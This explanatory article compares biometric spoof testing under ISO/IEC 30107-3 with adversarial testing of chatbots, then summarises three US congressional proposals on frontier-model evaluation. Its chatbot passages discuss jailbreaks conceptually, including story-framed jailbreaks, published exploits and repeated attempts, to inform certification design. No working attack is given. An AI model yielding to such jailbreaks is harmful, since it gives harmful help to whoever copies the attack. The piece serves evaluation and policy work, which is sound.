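Laboratories that test fingerprint readers and face recognition have combined adversarial testing with numerical pass marks for years. Testers try to fool the systems by holding up a photograph, pressing a silicone finger against a sensor or wearing a mask. The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023.

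The standard calls the fake an *attack instrument* and groups instruments into *species*. Fakes of the same species share a production method but copy different people. Paper photographs of 20 faces could form one species, for example, and silicone masks of the same 20 faces another. The tester then calculates an error rate for each species:

APCER = fakes accepted as genuine / fakes presented

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. Suppose a laboratory tests a face-recognition system with three species.

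| Species | Fakes presented | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a screen | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 30 | 20% |

Across all three species, the system accepted 33 of 450 fakes, or 7.3%. If the laboratory presented another 1,000 paper photographs and the system rejected them all, the combined rate would fall to 2.3%, but the system would be no safer from a mask. Reporting the rates separately prevents a tester from hiding a serious weakness behind many easy attacks, and the worst rate, 20%, is the one to look at.

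The standard also includes a measure, called BPCER, of how often the system mistakes a real person for a fake. This is needed because a phone that never unlocked would resist every mask. Measuring over-refusal serves the same purpose in a chatbot test.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass marks, so certification schemes and manufacturers set their own and define levels of attacker effort. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, distinguishes attacks that an untrained person can prepare within about a day (level A) from those that take more time and skill (level B). Google uses the same two levels in its compatibility rules for Android phones, which limit how often a sensor may accept a fake.

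| Sensor class | Limit for level A | Limit for level B | What the sensor may unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 7% | 20% | The phone, apps and protected encryption keys |
| Class 2 | 20% | 30% | The phone and apps |
| Class 1 | 30% | 40% | The phone |

The limits are stricter where a successful attack would do more damage. They also allow more failures against more capable attackers, so a buyer can see which threat each figure applies to. A scheme for email assistants could do both, perhaps with a stricter limit for sending messages than for summarising them.

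Species of attack are harder to define for language models than for phones. A laboratory can specify a mask's material and production steps and test masks made that way on every phone, although their quality will still vary. Jailbreaks that put a request into a story also share a method, but one story may fail on every model while another works on most of them. The error rate for "story jailbreaks" would therefore depend largely on who wrote the stories.

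Attacker effort also means something different for a chatbot. A mask attack requires a new mask for each victim, and the attacker has to get hold of the victim's phone. A jailbreak may take an expert two weeks to find, but anyone can copy it in seconds once it is public. A level B attack on a chatbot can therefore become a level A attack as soon as someone publishes it, so a certificate would need to cover what happens then.

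Pass marks like Android's are unsuitable for most chatbots because attackers can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to unlock a phone with a fake has an independent 7% chance of working, and the phone requires a passcode after five failures. The attacker then has about a 30% chance of getting in. With the same chance per attempt, an attacker who could make 200 attempts on a chatbot would almost certainly succeed. A scheme for chatbots would have to limit the chance of success across a whole series of attempts, or require account rules that end the series early.

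The results are also easier for the laboratory to score, because the phone either unlocks or stays locked. Certifying that a chatbot doesn't give harmful advice would first require agreement on who or what should judge its answers.

### Proposals in the US Congress

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring adversarial testing of frontier models (the most capable AI models) before release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

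Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

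If a regulator had to approve models before release, developers would no longer make the final decision, as they do under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The regulator would still have to decide which attackers a model must withstand, for how long, and how many successful attacks to allow. As of 4 December 2026, none of the three proposals was law.
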